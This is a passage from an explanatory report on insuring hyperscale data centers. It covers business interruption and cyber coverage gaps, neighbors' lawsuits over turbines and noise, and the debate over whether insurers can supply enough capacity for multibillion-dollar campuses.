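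The example also assumes that the fire closes the whole campus. If the 300 megawatts were spread equally over six buildings with separate switchgear, and the fire closed one, the insured rent would fall to $127.5 million. The owner's choice of limit therefore depends heavily on whether one failure can close every building. Clyde & Co thinks the long waits for power equipment also increase the chance that a business interruption or delay in start-up claim will use up the entire limit.

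Estimates based on the cost of downtime per minute are much larger. Claims Journal's *When the Cloud Goes Dark* (2026), by an adjuster at the claims company Sedgwick, cites an average of $8,851 a minute from an Emerson and Ponemon Institute study, while the campus in the example loses only about $1,000 of rent a minute. Over 17 months, the study's average would come to about $6.5 billion. But the study covered short outages, in which emergency work and lost customers cost a lot in a few hours, so its average is not a sound basis for estimating the cost of a closure of many months.

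### Claims by the tenant and its customers

The same fire would give the tenant a different claim. Its servers might be undamaged but have no power. Its own business interruption cover may not apply because nothing it owns has burned, and it would then have to claim on its contingent cover, for damage to another company's property. Bracewell warns that this cover often has a much lower limit. The tenant may stop paying rent, but it also loses the revenue meant to pay for the rent, the electricity and the chips, so its loss could easily exceed the landlord's.

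The tenant's customers are further from the damage and usually have less cover. The records of the City of Everett in Washington State include a property policy of the kind small businesses buy. It pays at most $10,000 for income lost after damage to a supplier's property, and nothing if the supplier lost only electronic data. Bigger companies can buy more cover. The contents page of a large-company policy in Crowell & Moring's *Mashantucket Complaint* lists "off premises data services property damage" as an additional coverage. Customers' losses can be large. An electrical failure in 2016 grounded about 2,000 Delta flights over three days and cost the airline $150 million, according to Claims Journal.

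Service contracts shield the operator from much of this loss. They commonly limit credits for missed availability to a share of the customer's fees and rule out claims for lost profits. Suppose a customer pays $200,000 a month, loses $3 million in sales, and has a contract that limits credits to one month's fees. The operator owes the customer at most $200,000, and the customer must insure or absorb the other $2.8 million. But an operator with a thousand such customers could still owe $200 million, and liability insurance mostly doesn't cover these credits.

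| Party | Main loss | Insurance that might pay | What restricts the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Rent and damaged switchgear | Property and business interruption | Waiting period, restoration period and limit |
| Tenant with undamaged servers | Revenue from computing | Contingent business interruption | Often a low limit for suppliers' damage |
| Tenant's customers | Their own sales | Contingent business interruption | Small limits and exclusions for data |

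Contract limits don't prevent lawsuits. After the Strasbourg fire, more than 140 OVHcloud customers joined a class action for over €10 million, according to Claims Journal. OVHcloud expected the fire to cost it €105 million, and its insurers committed to pay €58 million, or 55%. Claims Journal cites this gap as proof that "having insurance is not the same as being covered", but doesn't explain it. OVHcloud may have had a large deductible or a low limit, or it may have chosen to compensate customers when no policy required it to, and none of these would mean that the wording had failed.

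### Power failures and outages without damage

If the utility's equipment burns instead of the owner's, the campus still loses power, but the owner's claim is much weaker. Policies commonly exclude public power failures. An owner can buy service interruption cover to fill this gap, but it usually has its own conditions. The Lloyd's model contract, for example, has a separate waiting period for it. If this cover also had a $50 million limit, it would pay for little more than one month of rent in the example.

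This gap could matter a lot because power problems cause 45% of data center outages, according to Uptime Institute figures cited in Risk & Insurance's *Data Centers Powering AI Create Unprecedented Risk Accumulation Challenges for Insurers*. That figure doesn't separate public grid failures from failures of the data center's own batteries and switchgear, which an equipment breakdown extension might cover.

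McGuireWoods' *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* (2026), a warning from another law firm that represents policyholders, expects disputes over how directly a damaged supplier must serve the data center. For instance, an explosion might damage a gas pipeline to the power station that supplies the campus. A policy that covers only damage to "direct" suppliers might not cover the loss, because the direct supplier is the power station, which isn't damaged.

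Owners may also shut down on purpose to protect their equipment when the grid is unstable or cooling water runs short. McGuireWoods advises them to argue that loss of function can count as physical loss. This argument is unlikely to work under an ordinary policy. Most US courts rejected a similar one from businesses that closed during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the Ohio server ruling also weighs against it. An owner worried about such a shutdown would do better to buy cover that explicitly includes it.

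An outage can also happen without physical damage. Covington gives the hypothetical example of an attempted cyberattack that triggers an automatic lockdown. The site stops working, and customers file multimillion-dollar claims. A cyber policy would be most likely to pay for the operator's lost income, since many cyber policies don't require physical damage. But some limit what they pay for a "widespread event" that hits many policyholders at once. This limit is most likely to apply to the outages that insurers fear most, such as the failure of a major cloud region.

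### Unfinished buildings and defective work

AM Best expects disputes over when a project counts as complete. Insurance Journal's *Willis’ Haitsch*, an interview with George Haitsch of the insurance broker Willis, shows why. Haitsch describes campuses where 15 or 20 buildings open at different times and some rooms within a building open before others.

If a pipe bursts in a half-occupied building a week after the tenant moves in, the builders risk insurer could argue that the occupied half is already operating, while the operational property insurer could argue that the contractor still controls the building. The dispute matters more when the owner loses income, because the two policies often have different limits and waiting periods for it. In the rent example, a two-month waiting period instead of a one-month one would cost the owner another $45 million.

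Willis says it has removed this problem with a program that runs from construction through operation "without any handovers". If one group of insurers covers both stages on the same terms, it has little reason to argue about which stage a loss belongs to. This is a good solution, although Willis earns money by selling it. Claims still require physical damage, and losses from a grid blackout are no easier to claim for. A tenant that insures its servers separately may also still need to prove whose pipe burst and when.

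Defective work causes a different argument, because insurers won't pay to redo bad work but may pay for damage it causes. If a badly poured concrete slab cracks, the owner sees the cracks as physical damage, while the insurer sees replacing the slab as the cost of doing the job properly. Whether the insurer has to pay can depend on a few words in the exclusion, and those words vary among policies.

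At least one data center project has already led to a coverage lawsuit. Navigators Specialty sued a client facing arbitration over a project in California. *Judge Won't Rethink Insurer's Duty To Cover Data Center Row* (Monterose, 2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed the insurer's claims and then refused to let it ask for reconsideration.

### Silent cyber

AM Best is concerned about "silent cyber" risk, which can arise when a property policy covers "all risks" of physical damage and doesn't mention hacking. An owner can then argue that the policy covers servers ruined by hackers, just as it covers servers ruined by fire. The insurer may reply that it never charged for that risk.

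Bracewell uses the term for a different problem. It says many property policies now have broad cyber exclusions, while separate cyber policies may not pay for physical damage. In that case, the property policy clearly excludes the loss rather than being silent on it, and the owner has a gap between the two policies. An owner whose policies both clearly exclude the loss probably can't win in court, as one with a silent policy might.

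Suppose hackers disable the cooling at a data center whose owner also owns the servers. The attack ruins $300 million of equipment, and the owner loses $135 million of income after the waiting period. A property policy that covers the attack like any other accident could pay all $435 million. If the property policy excludes cyberattacks, and the cyber policy excludes physical damage and has a $100 million limit, the owner recovers $100 million for the same loss, which is $335 million less.

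BRG describes a scenario of this kind, in which a breach of the building management system leads to a cascading outage. BRG is a consulting firm that advises on such problems, so its scenario shows how a loss could happen but not how often. Such a claim would be especially hard to settle if the attackers only changed a setting and a faulty pump turned that change into an outage, because the property insurer could blame the attack and the cyber insurer could blame the pump.

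McGuireWoods expects some insurers to refuse claims when they suspect that a government was behind a cyberattack but can't prove it. Many cyber policies already have war exclusions, so the dispute would be over the evidence. Investigators may take months to identify the attackers, and an owner with loan payments due can't wait that long.

Better wording could solve much of this problem. An owner can ask the property insurer to explicitly cover physical damage from a cyberattack, or buy a policy designed for that loss. Insurers would then have to decide how much of this damage they can afford to cover, since one piece of malicious software could damage many data centers at once.

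### One claim and dozens of insurers

Large insurance programs lead to more of these disputes. According to Snape, brokers say that Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, offers at most about $250 million for one construction project, so $10 billion of cover would take 40 or more insurers. Bracewell warns that the policies in such a program can have different wordings and claims procedures, and that insurers may reach different conclusions about the same fire.

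The insurers' interests can also differ when their policy wording is identical. For example, the $765 million rent claim might fall on a primary layer of $500 million and an excess layer of $500 million, both covering only lost income. The owner says repairs should take 18 months, but the insurers' expert says 12. After the waiting period, the expert's estimate leaves 11 insured months, or $495 million.

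| Repair time accepted | Total payment | Primary layer pays | Excess layer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $495 million | $495 million | $0 |
| 18 months | $765 million | $500 million | $265 million |

The primary insurers would gain almost nothing by disputing the extra six months, but the excess insurers have $265 million at stake and may fight a claim that the primary insurers would readily settle.

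Bracewell recommends agreeing on consistent wording and a claims process before any loss, and says buyers have the power to ask for this because insurers are eager for the business. But it worries that insurers competing for customers may sell cover they don't fully understand, and then dispute the first unusual claim. Claims Journal similarly recommends choosing an adjuster in advance. Both recommendations would bring work to the people making them, but following them would cost little compared with a delay in a claim of this size.

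### Lawsuits from the neighbors

Several lawsuits that bear on AM Best's high rating for environmental liability have begun or moved forward since its report came out. Most concern noise or air pollution.

The most advanced lawsuit concerns the gas turbines that power a data center of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now a unit of SpaceX. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued on April 14, 2026, alleging that xAI and a subsidiary ran 27 turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without the permits that the Clean Air Act requires, according to *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026). On October 19, Judge Debra Brown rejected the US Justice Department's attempt to end the case. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reported that the court then refused xAI's own request to dismiss it. The two decisions allow the NAACP to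 try to prove its claims but do not settle whether xAI broke the law.

xAI also faces neighbors who can't sleep. In September, the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) filed a federal class action for residents of southern Memphis, just across the state line. Fearn (2026), in *Data Center Noise Is Keeping Neighbors Up*, reports that xAI has spent more than $20 million on a wall, an earthen barrier and trees, but people over a mile away still complain of a constant rumble.

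On December 2, residents of Vineland, New Jersey, sued Microsoft, the cloud company Nebius and the data center company DataOne. Their lawyers, who include Lieff Cabraser (2026), allege nuisance, negligence, trespass and violations of local noise rules. State regulators had already fined DataOne more than $1 million in September for running 62 gas generators without a permit. Two earlier noise suits named only the campus owner, according to TechSpot's *Families who can't sleep near a New Jersey data center* (2026). By suing Microsoft and Nebius as well, residents may bring several companies' liability policies into a dispute over one site.

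Residents of Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, allege that a low hum from a Microsoft data center has reduced the value of their homes (Freedman, 2026, *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances*). Michigan residents have sued the operator Hyperscale Data over constant noise (Mogg, 2026, *Residents In Michigan Are Suing A Data Center Over Noise Pollution*). Georgia residents are instead challenging a county's handling of a proposed campus, with concerns that include the environment and electricity costs (Krugman, 2026, *Georgia Residents Sue Over OpenAI Data Center*).

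| Place | Data center | Main complaint | Reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southaven, Mississippi | xAI | Turbines without air permits | Court refused to dismiss, no ruling on liability |
| Memphis, Tennessee | xAI | Noise and vibration | Filed September 2026 |
| Vineland, New Jersey | DataOne, Nebius and Microsoft | Noise and vibration | Filed December 2026 |
| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | Microsoft | Low hum and lower home values | Reported September 2026 |
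| Michigan | Hyperscale Data | Constant noise | Reported August 2026 |
| Georgia | Proposed OpenAI campus | County's handling of the project | Reported September 2026 |

More suits seem likely, given a Pew Research Center estimate, cited by Fearn, that 42% of US adults live within five miles of an existing or planned data center. But these cases are new, and the reports describe no verdict or settlement in any of them, so the cases are better evidence of how often neighbors sue than of how much the suits will cost.

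### Would liability insurance pay?

A standard general liability policy probably wouldn't cover claims over air pollution. These policies have long had a pollution exclusion, which the Illinois Supreme Court read broadly in January 2026 in *Griffith Foods International, Inc. v. National Union Fire Insurance Company*. Residents had sued over illnesses that they blamed on decades of ethylene oxide emissions from a plant that sterilized medical equipment. The plant had a state permit for the emissions, so its owners argued that they weren't pollution under the policy. The court ruled that a permit has "no relevance" to whether the exclusion applies, and observed that the owners wouldn't have needed one if the gas had not been pollution.

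A campus with gas turbines faces the same problem. The exclusion in that case covers injury from the release of smoke, fumes, gases and other pollutants into the atmosphere, which describes turbine exhaust well. A valid permit wouldn't help in Illinois, and an operator accused of having no permit is in an even weaker position. The federal Third Circuit appeals court also ruled for an insurer over ethylene oxide emissions, according to Simpson Thacher's *Third Circuit and Illinois Supreme Court Each Hold That a Pollution Exclusion* (2026). A lawyer for insurers said in Bloomberg Government's *Insurers Score Decisive Win in Illinois on Pollution Exclusion* that the Illinois decision means insurers don't have to cover even defense costs for those emissions.

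The NAACP case would be a poor fit for general liability insurance even without the exclusion. The policy pays damages for injury or property damage, while citizens who sue under the Clean Air Act can win court orders and penalties that go to the government. DataOne's fine falls outside the policy for the same reason.

Policyholders have a better chance of coverage for noise, which isn't on the list of pollutants, although an insurer could try to describe it as an "irritant". Morgan Lewis thinks general liability policies might apply to suits over sound and vibration. Standard policies often count the loss of use of property as property damage, which may include residents being unable to use their bedrooms or gardens. A fall in a home's price is less likely to qualify by itself. If any part of a suit could be covered, the insurer may also have to pay for the policyholder's lawyers, which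 matters when a case lasts for years.

Insurers can reply, however, that liability policies generally cover accidents and exclude harm that the policyholder expected. An operator that runs its generators around the clock after hundreds of complaints will struggle to call the noise an accident. Insurance may therefore be more likely to cover early complaints about a generator than later ones.

McGuireWoods points to another possible gap created by new optional exclusions for harm "arising out of" generative AI. The firm fears that these could apply to AI tools that control buildings or predict maintenance. They seem unlikely to apply to a noise or smoke claim, since generative AI doesn't cause a turbine's noise. The exclusions matter more to companies that sell AI services from the site.

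None of these lawsuits involves the kind of claim AM Best describes, in which neighbors run short of water or power and sue for property damage. State governments are handling many of those conflicts before they become damage claims. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 Minnesota law that requires officials to address conflicts over water before permitting data centers that would consume more than 100 million gallons a year. In Kansas, new rules make very large power users pay at least 80% of the bill for their contracted demand, even if they use less. These measures raise data center owners' costs without creating insurance claims.

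The lawsuits therefore support a high rating for the chance of an environmental claim against a data center, but for different reasons from AM Best's. They don't show that general liability insurers will pay much. The Illinois court noted that insurers sell separate pollution policies, and the insurers that sell them have more reason to worry about gas turbines.

The sums in the noise cases are also modest for a hyperscale campus. If 2,000 households each won $25,000, the total would be $50 million, about one month's rent from the 300-megawatt site. A court order could cost the owner more. Fearn reports that most of the suits don't seek to close data centers, but the Vineland residents want the court to stop the noise. If a judge ordered the generators off and the site had no other power, the owner could lose $45 million a month. Its business interruption policy would probably pay nothing,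 because no property had been damaged.

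## How much insurance the market sells

Even a well-worded policy pays no more than its limit, and limits for the biggest data centers are far below what the sites are worth. Sedat Kunt told ENR that the limit for a very large project tends to be between $1.5 billion and $3.5 billion across Marsh's clients. Kunt values these projects at $5 billion to $25 billion, up from $1 billion to $2.5 billion two years earlier. For a $10 billion project, Kunt would start with a limit of $2.5 billion and adjust it after detailed modelling.

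Much higher limits are rare. Kunt knew of only three placements (sets of policies that a broker arranges for one buyer) above $5 billion in the whole industry. In Insurance Insider's *Data centre dispatches*, Edward Samengo-Turner of the underwriting firm The Fidelis Partnership says construction programs usually stop at $3 billion to $4 billion, while buyers want to insure more than $10 billion.

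Marsh could place $8 billion or even $9 billion, according to Kunt, for an owner that didn't need delay in start-up cover. Adding this cover reduces the amount Marsh can place because each insurer caps what it can lose on one project, and lost rent uses up part of the cap. An insurer willing to risk $250 million on a $2.5 billion building can take 10% of the risk if it covers only physical damage, so the broker needs ten such insurers. If the policy also covers $2.5 billion in rent that the owner could lose after a fire, the insurer can take only 5%, and the broker needs twenty.

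Developers that borrow have the most trouble with this, because their lenders usually require the cover. The companies best able to pay for a loss themselves can often go without it, so they can buy the highest limits for physical damage.

Estimates of what a single insurer will provide also vary a lot. S&P Global Ratings understands that some large commercial insurers now offer limits "in the low single-digit billions" for one data center, while Snape reports about $250 million for Munich Re. These figures probably measure different things, since Munich Re's is "net" capacity, the amount it keeps, and S&P's limits may include what insurers pass on to reinsurers. For example, an insurer that sold a $2 billion limit and reinsured 85% of it would keep only $300 million.

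Building in phases also lets owners cover a large project with a smaller limit. Amy Iannone of DPR Construction, a large contractor, told ENR that big projects increasingly use endorsements that remove finished buildings from the builders risk policy while work continues elsewhere. On the eight-building, $20 billion campus in the earlier example, a developer that built two buildings at a time would need builders risk on only $5 billion of property. But the finished buildings would still need operational cover, so an insurer involved in both stages would gain little.

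### The brokers' programs

Brokers have responded to the demand by arranging programs in advance. Typically, a group of insurers agrees on how much coverage it is willing to provide for projects that meet certain conditions, so the broker doesn't have to assemble a tower of coverage from scratch for each one.

Aon's Data Center Lifecycle Insurance Program has grown especially fast. Insurance Journal's *Aon Expands Data Center Lifecycle Insurance Program to $2.5B* (2026) reported that the program's limit rose from $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion in January. The limit rose to $3.5 billion in April, and Aon (2026) announced $5 billion in July. The $5 billion covers construction, delay in start-up, and property damage and business interruption at operating sites. Limits for other risks are much lower, at $400 million for cyber and technology errors, $500 million for cargo, and $100 million for liability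 to third parties in the United States.

Marsh has separate programs for construction and operation. It launched Nimbus, its construction program, in June 2025, and the program now offers up to $2.7 billion of cover, including delay in start-up (Insurance Journal, 2026). Willis worked with Zurich on the Digital Infrastructure Protector, which combines building, operational property, marine and cargo cover in one policy with more than $3 billion of capacity (Insurance Journal, 2026). FM, which insures property directly, raised its data center capacity from $2 billion to $5 billion in January 2026 (Lerner, 2026, *Insurers, brokers react to data center boom*).

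| Program | Stage covered | Latest limit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh, Nimbus | Construction | Up to $2.7 billion | January 2026 |
| FM | FM's own property cover | $5 billion | January 2026 |
| Willis and Zurich, Digital Infrastructure Protector | Construction and operation | More than $3 billion | April 2026 |
| Aon, Data Center Lifecycle Insurance Program | Construction and operation | Up to $5 billion | July 2026 |
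| Marsh, Stratus | Operation | Up to $10 billion | August 2026 |

Stratus has by far the largest limit in the table, but that limit is also the least certain. Marsh (2026) describes Stratus as an exchange in which 30 providers of capital "will evaluate each risk individually", so any of them can turn down a particular campus. Recamara (2026) reports in *Marsh launches $10 billion property exchange for data center risk* that Marsh had approached around 80 insurers and Lloyd's syndicates and had verbal commitments for a little over $4 billion, or 30% to 40% of its target. Even $4 billion would exceed the usual limits Kunt describes, but verbal commitments are much weaker than signed policies.

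The limits in the table add up to about $26 billion, but nobody could buy that much for one site, so the total doesn't show that a $20 billion campus could be fully insured. Nimbus and Stratus cover different stages, and several programs may use the same insurers. Aon's $5 billion includes "other leading facilities and products" as well as its own panel of insurers. Kunt told ENR that reaching higher limits means using FM, so FM's capacity may already be part of what Marsh expects to place.

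For example, suppose four brokers each have a $3 billion program with 12 insurers, and each insurer will risk at most $250 million at one campus. If the same 12 insurers are in all four programs, a campus can get $3 billion of cover, not $12 billion. If only six insurers are in all four programs and each program has six others of its own, there are 30 insurers, and the campus can get $7.5 billion. None of the brokers publishes a list of participants that would allow this calculation for the real programs.

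### The case for a shortage

Patricia Kwan, a credit analyst at S&P, told ENR that the insured portion of a hyperscale campus is "only a third, maybe at best half" of its total value. The article's subheading instead gives a third to half as the share of project values outside traditional insurance. On a $20 billion campus, $10 billion to about $13 billion would be uninsured by Kwan's estimate, and about $7 billion to $10 billion by the subheading's.

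Rosanes (2026) may have repeated the mistake in *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates*, writing in November that "up to half" of a campus's value may be uninsured. If this figure comes from Kwan's estimate, it should be *at least* half.

Kwan's figure is an analyst's judgment, and the published accounts include no data to support it. Kunt's starting limit of $2.5 billion on a $10 billion project would cover 25% of the value, and $3.5 billion on a $25 billion project would cover 14%. Kwan may be counting the tenant's separate insurance on its servers, which isn't in Kunt's figures, or thinking of somewhat smaller campuses.

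S&P expects the gap to last. Its report says business interruption and losses of computing equipment at operating sites will probably remain self-insured or only partly insured. Kwan's colleague Charles-Marie Delpuech told ENR that the industry is "disciplined and cautious" about these projects. The gap is therefore partly the insurers' choice, and they could offer more coverage if prices rose or a longer loss record reassured them.

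Insurers say the same. Kelly Kinzer, Zurich's global head of construction, said "there simply is not enough insurance capacity in the marketplace today", according to Claims Journal's *Zurich Sees Data Center Boom Spurring Insurance Securitization* (2026). Michael LaRocca of Swiss Re told a risk management conference that demand is growing exponentially but capacity cannot grow that way, Snape reports.

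Some brokers agree. *Digital infrastructure expansion requires push in ILS and ART solutions* (Willard, 2026) reports that Aon said in June that traditional insurance markets were struggling to absorb the exposures. Six weeks later, Aon announced its $5 billion program. A program can grow and still be too small, but the shortage also gives customers a good reason to consider what Aon sells.

Reports of a shortage have continued despite the summer's expansions. In September, *Data centers have an insurance problem* (McDonnell, 2026) called skeptical insurers the latest headache for developers. In November, *Data center scale is maxing out US insurance limits* (Sanjose, 2026) reported that construction in storm-prone states was worsening the capacity problem.

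### What lenders ask for

Much of the demand for very high limits comes from lenders, who often want the full construction cost covered. Swiss Re says the industry can supply only a fraction of that coverage at competitive rates (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment is reshaping commercial risk pools*). Kinzer blames private credit in particular, saying that as private lenders have financed more of these projects, they have pushed owners to buy full limits instead of agreeing to a lower cap.

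An example shows why a lender would want this. Suppose a developer borrows $8 billion to build a $10 billion campus and buys insurance with a $2.5 billion limit. A tornado then does $6 billion of damage. The remaining property is worth $4 billion and the insurance pays $2.5 billion, so $6.5 billion backs an $8 billion loan, and the lender is $1.5 billion short unless someone has guaranteed the rest.

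A full-value policy would remove that shortfall but may be expensive. If the chance of such a tornado were 1 in 1,000 each year, the lender's average loss would be $1.5 million a year, or about 0.02% of the loan. The lender could accept the lower limit in return for a slightly higher interest rate. It would want more than an extra 0.02%, because the odds are uncertain and a single loss would be severe, but the extra interest might still cost the borrower less than the premiums on several billion dollars of additional cover.

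The arrangement depends on the lender trusting the engineers' estimate. Kwan told Snape that insurers prefer limits that reflect a maximum loss, but that lenders often resist them. Kwan added that the project's sponsor or developer eventually bears the uninsured risk, which also affects the credit rating of the data center's debt. Weak insurance can therefore make a campus more expensive to finance even if no storm hits it.

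### The case that owners buy too much

Willis argues that the market is keeping up. In a July 2026 report, it estimated that insurers worldwide could provide up to $15 billion of cover for a large data center risk and said many firms may be buying cover "beyond their actual exposure", according to InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* (2026). George Haitsch of Willis told Insurance Journal (2026) in May that the market was "scaling along with the opportunity".

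Willis advises owners to estimate realistic losses first and then buy a limit that fits. It also recommends spending on flood protection, stronger roofs and similar measures early in the design. Risk & Insurance's *Data Centers Are Overbuying Insurance* (2026) reports Willis's claim that clients who did this have obtained lower limits, better financing terms and improved S&P ratings, but it names no clients and gives no amounts.

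Willis sells the analysis it recommends, so it benefits if owners think they need more modelling. But brokers often earn commissions on premiums, so telling clients to buy less insurance could cost Willis money. By contrast, talk of a shortage helps insurers such as Zurich and Swiss Re defend high prices and persuade lenders to accept lower limits. S&P doesn't sell insurance, so its view of the shortage is somewhat more persuasive.

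Another broker, Lockton, recommends limits suited to the business rather than "defaulting to the minimum available", according to Insurance Business' *Data center buildout pushing insurers toward reinsurance and global capacity*. That advice could lead to either higher or lower limits. An owner with a small policy and a large loan, for example, could end up buying more.

### Where the two sides disagree

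S&P and Willis disagree partly because Kwan compares the available cover with the full value of a campus, while Willis compares it with the largest loss an owner should realistically expect. The table lists the main figures in order for a campus that costs $20 billion to build.

| Figure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Marsh's usual limits for very large projects | $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion |
| Limit for a severe fire in the earlier invented example | $3 billion |
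| Most that Marsh could place without delay in start-up cover | $8 billion to $9 billion |
| Swiss Re's Jimmy Keime on a severe natural catastrophe at one site | Close to $10 billion |
| Willis's estimate of global capacity | Up to $15 billion |
| Full construction cost | $20 billion |

Neither side would dispute the ends of this table, where owners can buy enough insurance for a fire that destroys one building but can't buy $20 billion of cover. Kwan's remark that nobody can find "enough capacity for $20 billion concentrated in one location" is consistent with Willis's figure of $15 billion.

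Willis's figure of $15 billion implies that an owner who wanted $10 billion of cover could get it, while Kinzer and LaRocca suggest that this would be very hard. The reports on Willis's figure don't explain how Willis reached it, what that much cover would cost, or whether it includes lost income. Swiss Re's complaint is specifically about what insurers can supply at competitive rates, so both views could be right if the last several billion dollars are available only at a price that few owners would pay.

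Actual sales don't show which side is right. Kunt knew of only three placements above $5 billion, and that was before Aon's and Marsh's largest announcements. There may have been so few because many other owners tried to buy that much and failed, which would be strong evidence of a shortage, or because most looked at their maximum loss and stopped at $3 billion, which would support Willis. Kunt describes owners as taking "calculated risk", which favors Willis, while Kinzer's account of lenders pushing for full limits favors the other side. A count of owners who asked for more than $5 billion and couldn't get it would help, but nobody has published one.

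The more important disagreement is over how far to trust the estimate of maximum loss. If an owner cuts its limit from $6 billion to $3 billion based on a fire estimate, and a tornado then causes $6 billion in damage, the original limit was not too high. Good modelling should include the tornado, and Willis would presumably agree, but the models remain untested at this scale.

Willis is probably right about many ordinary projects, since most data centers are worth less than $2 billion and their owners can insure them in full. Full-value cover is in short supply for campuses worth $20 billion or more, but the shortage matters mainly when a lender requires that cover or the owner couldn't survive a loss well above the policy limit.

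### Premiums and one very large loss

Almost every article about this market repeats a forecast that global data center premiums will rise from $10.6 billion in 2026 to $24.2 billion in 2030. Swiss Re took the forecast from Aon for its March study, and most later accounts credit Swiss Re. Recamara attributes nearly the same figures to Allianz Commercial, and Allianz Commercial (2026) does give $24 billion for 2030. All of these figures probably come from a single forecast rather than from several that agree.

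Rosanes (2026), in *Aon expands data center insurance program to $5bn amid capacity crunch*, describes the increase as "nearly double", although $24.2 billion is about 2.3 times $10.6 billion. The increase implies growth of about 23% a year, and at that steady rate premiums from 2026 through 2030 would total about $84 billion. Ivan Gonzalez, who runs Swiss Re's corporate insurance business, gives a similar estimate of up to $90 billion by 2030. But Claims Journal cites $134 billion for the same five years, a figure that also came from a broker at Aon. That total may include types of insurance that the annual figures leave out.

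S&P's figure of $10 billion for 2026 may measure something else, though it also looks like confirmation. In its report, S&P calls it "new premiums" from rising demand. In Carrier Management (2026), an S&P analyst limits it to hyperscale data centers, and Snape describes it as construction-related cover alone. S&P compares it with the roughly $5 billion a year that airlines and other customers pay for aviation insurance. Data center insurance is clearly a big business already, even though the figure's scope is uncertain.

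The premium is still small next to the worst losses. A $10 billion loss of the kind Keime described would equal 94% of the $10.6 billion premium for 2026, and insurers don't have all of it available for one disaster. If commissions and expenses take 30% and ordinary claims take 40%, about $3.2 billion a year is left, and insurers would need just over three years of that to pay for the loss. With 2030's premium and the same percentages, they would need about 17 months.

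The comparison may make the business look worse than it is. If a $10 billion loss happened somewhere in the world once every 20 years, it would cost an average of $500 million a year, or less than 5% of the 2026 premium. Insurers can also draw on profits from other business in a bad year. But nobody knows whether once in 20 years is about right. A loss of that size every four years would cost an average of $2.5 billion a year and use up most of the $3.2 billion.

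The low limits that worry lenders also protect insurers by capping what they would pay. If the owner had a $3.5 billion limit and the tenant had another $3.5 billion on its servers, a $10 billion loss would cost their insurers at most $7 billion. Kunt thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $2 billion to $2.5 billion, but would examine pricing and underwriting more closely afterward.

This helps explain why S&P expects no near-term effect on insurers' credit ratings. It says insurers started 2026 in a strong position and that the amounts each one keeps after reinsurance are still "relatively modest". S&P will watch how insurers manage accumulation. It published this view in April, before Aon and Marsh announced their highest limits. However, higher program limits would affect ratings only if individual insurers also kept more of the risk.

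### What the insurance costs

Little evidence on prices is public, because brokers negotiate each large placement privately and announcements of new programs give limits but not rates. CRE Daily's *Data Centers Face Insurance Strain As Development Surges* says insurance can take up to 10% of a development budget. That share can't be typical, because S&P expects annual investment in data centers to exceed $300 billion by 2027, and 10% of that would be $30 billion, almost three times the global premium forecast for 2026.

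Competition probably keeps prices down on the first few billion dollars of cover. Claims Journal notes that insurers want new revenue because premium growth has slowed elsewhere, and Kunt told ENR there is "so much capacity right now in the market". Cover can still be scarce at the highest limits, because an insurer may compete hard for a share of a $2 billion limit but have no interest in helping to extend it to $15 billion.

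The higher layers can be expensive even when they are very unlikely to pay. Take a layer that covers losses between $3 billion and $10 billion, and suppose only a severe tornado could reach it. At the invented rate used earlier, such a tornado hits a given campus with a chance of 0.045% a year. Even if every hit used up the whole layer, the average cost would be:

$7 billion × 0.00045 ≈ $3.2 million a year

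But someone must be able to pay $7 billion if the tornado comes. If investors set aside the full amount and wanted an extra 5% a year for putting it at risk, the insurance would cost $350 million a year, more than 100 times the average loss. An insurer can charge much less if the same capital also supports policies on unrelated risks, because those policies are unlikely to all pay out at once. If the $7 billion backed ten such layers in different places, each would need to contribute only $35 million a year.

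Clusters of campuses weaken this advantage. Losses on ten layers around Abilene wouldn't be independent, so the insurer would need more capital for each layer. This is probably a large part of why Swiss Re says full limits aren't available at competitive rates. It also suggests that the rate for a campus with a dozen neighbors would be much higher than for an identical campus that stood alone.

CRE Daily reports warnings that a direct hit on a data center campus could raise premiums sharply and lead insurers to restrict cover. Owners partway through a long construction project may be protected until their policies expire, but those seeking cover for the next phase would have to pay the higher premiums.

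### Captives and the owner's own money

Whatever insurers don't cover stays with the owner, the tenant or their lenders. Hyperscalers often manage their share through captives. Michael Serricchio, who leads Marsh's captive business in the United States and Canada, expects "explosive growth" in the use of captives for data centers (Naik, 2026, *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*). He wouldn't discuss individual companies, which makes the claim hard to check, and Marsh earns fees from setting up and managing captives.

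Oil and gas companies pioneered captives about five decades ago to cover losses that were hard to insure, such as oil spills. Snape compares the hyperscalers with ExxonMobil and Chevron, which have long insured deepwater projects themselves. If a captive has a good year, its parent keeps the profit and can reinvest the premiums. According to Naik, AM Best found that the roughly 150 US captives it rates saved their owners more than $8 billion over five years.

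That is an average of about $11 million a year for each captive, which is useful but tiny compared with the cost of a damaged campus. Naik also cites a worldwide count of more than 6,000 captives with about $240 billion in premiums, or around $40 million each. A captive of that size would need reinsurance or its parent's money to pay a $3 billion claim.

An uninsured $10 billion loss would hurt one of the largest technology companies but wouldn't threaten it. Forecasts put capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers above $600 billion in 2026, an average of more than $120 billion each, so the loss would equal about one month's capital spending for one of them. For a developer with $2 billion of its own money in a $10 billion campus, an uninsured loss of about $3.3 billion would wipe out its investment.

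The share of value that insurers cover is a poor measure of how serious the insurance gap is, because a hyperscaler that insures only a quarter of its campus may be safer than a developer that insures half. Recamara reports that Marsh designed Stratus partly with this difference in mind, to serve smaller operators as well as hyperscalers that still want outside insurance.

### Insurance-linked securities

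Investors are the other possible source of money. They can buy insurance-linked securities, which lose them money when specified insured losses occur. The best-known kind is the catastrophe bond. Investors pay in the full amount at the start and earn interest on it. They get their money back at the end unless a qualifying disaster happens, in which case some or all of it pays for the loss.

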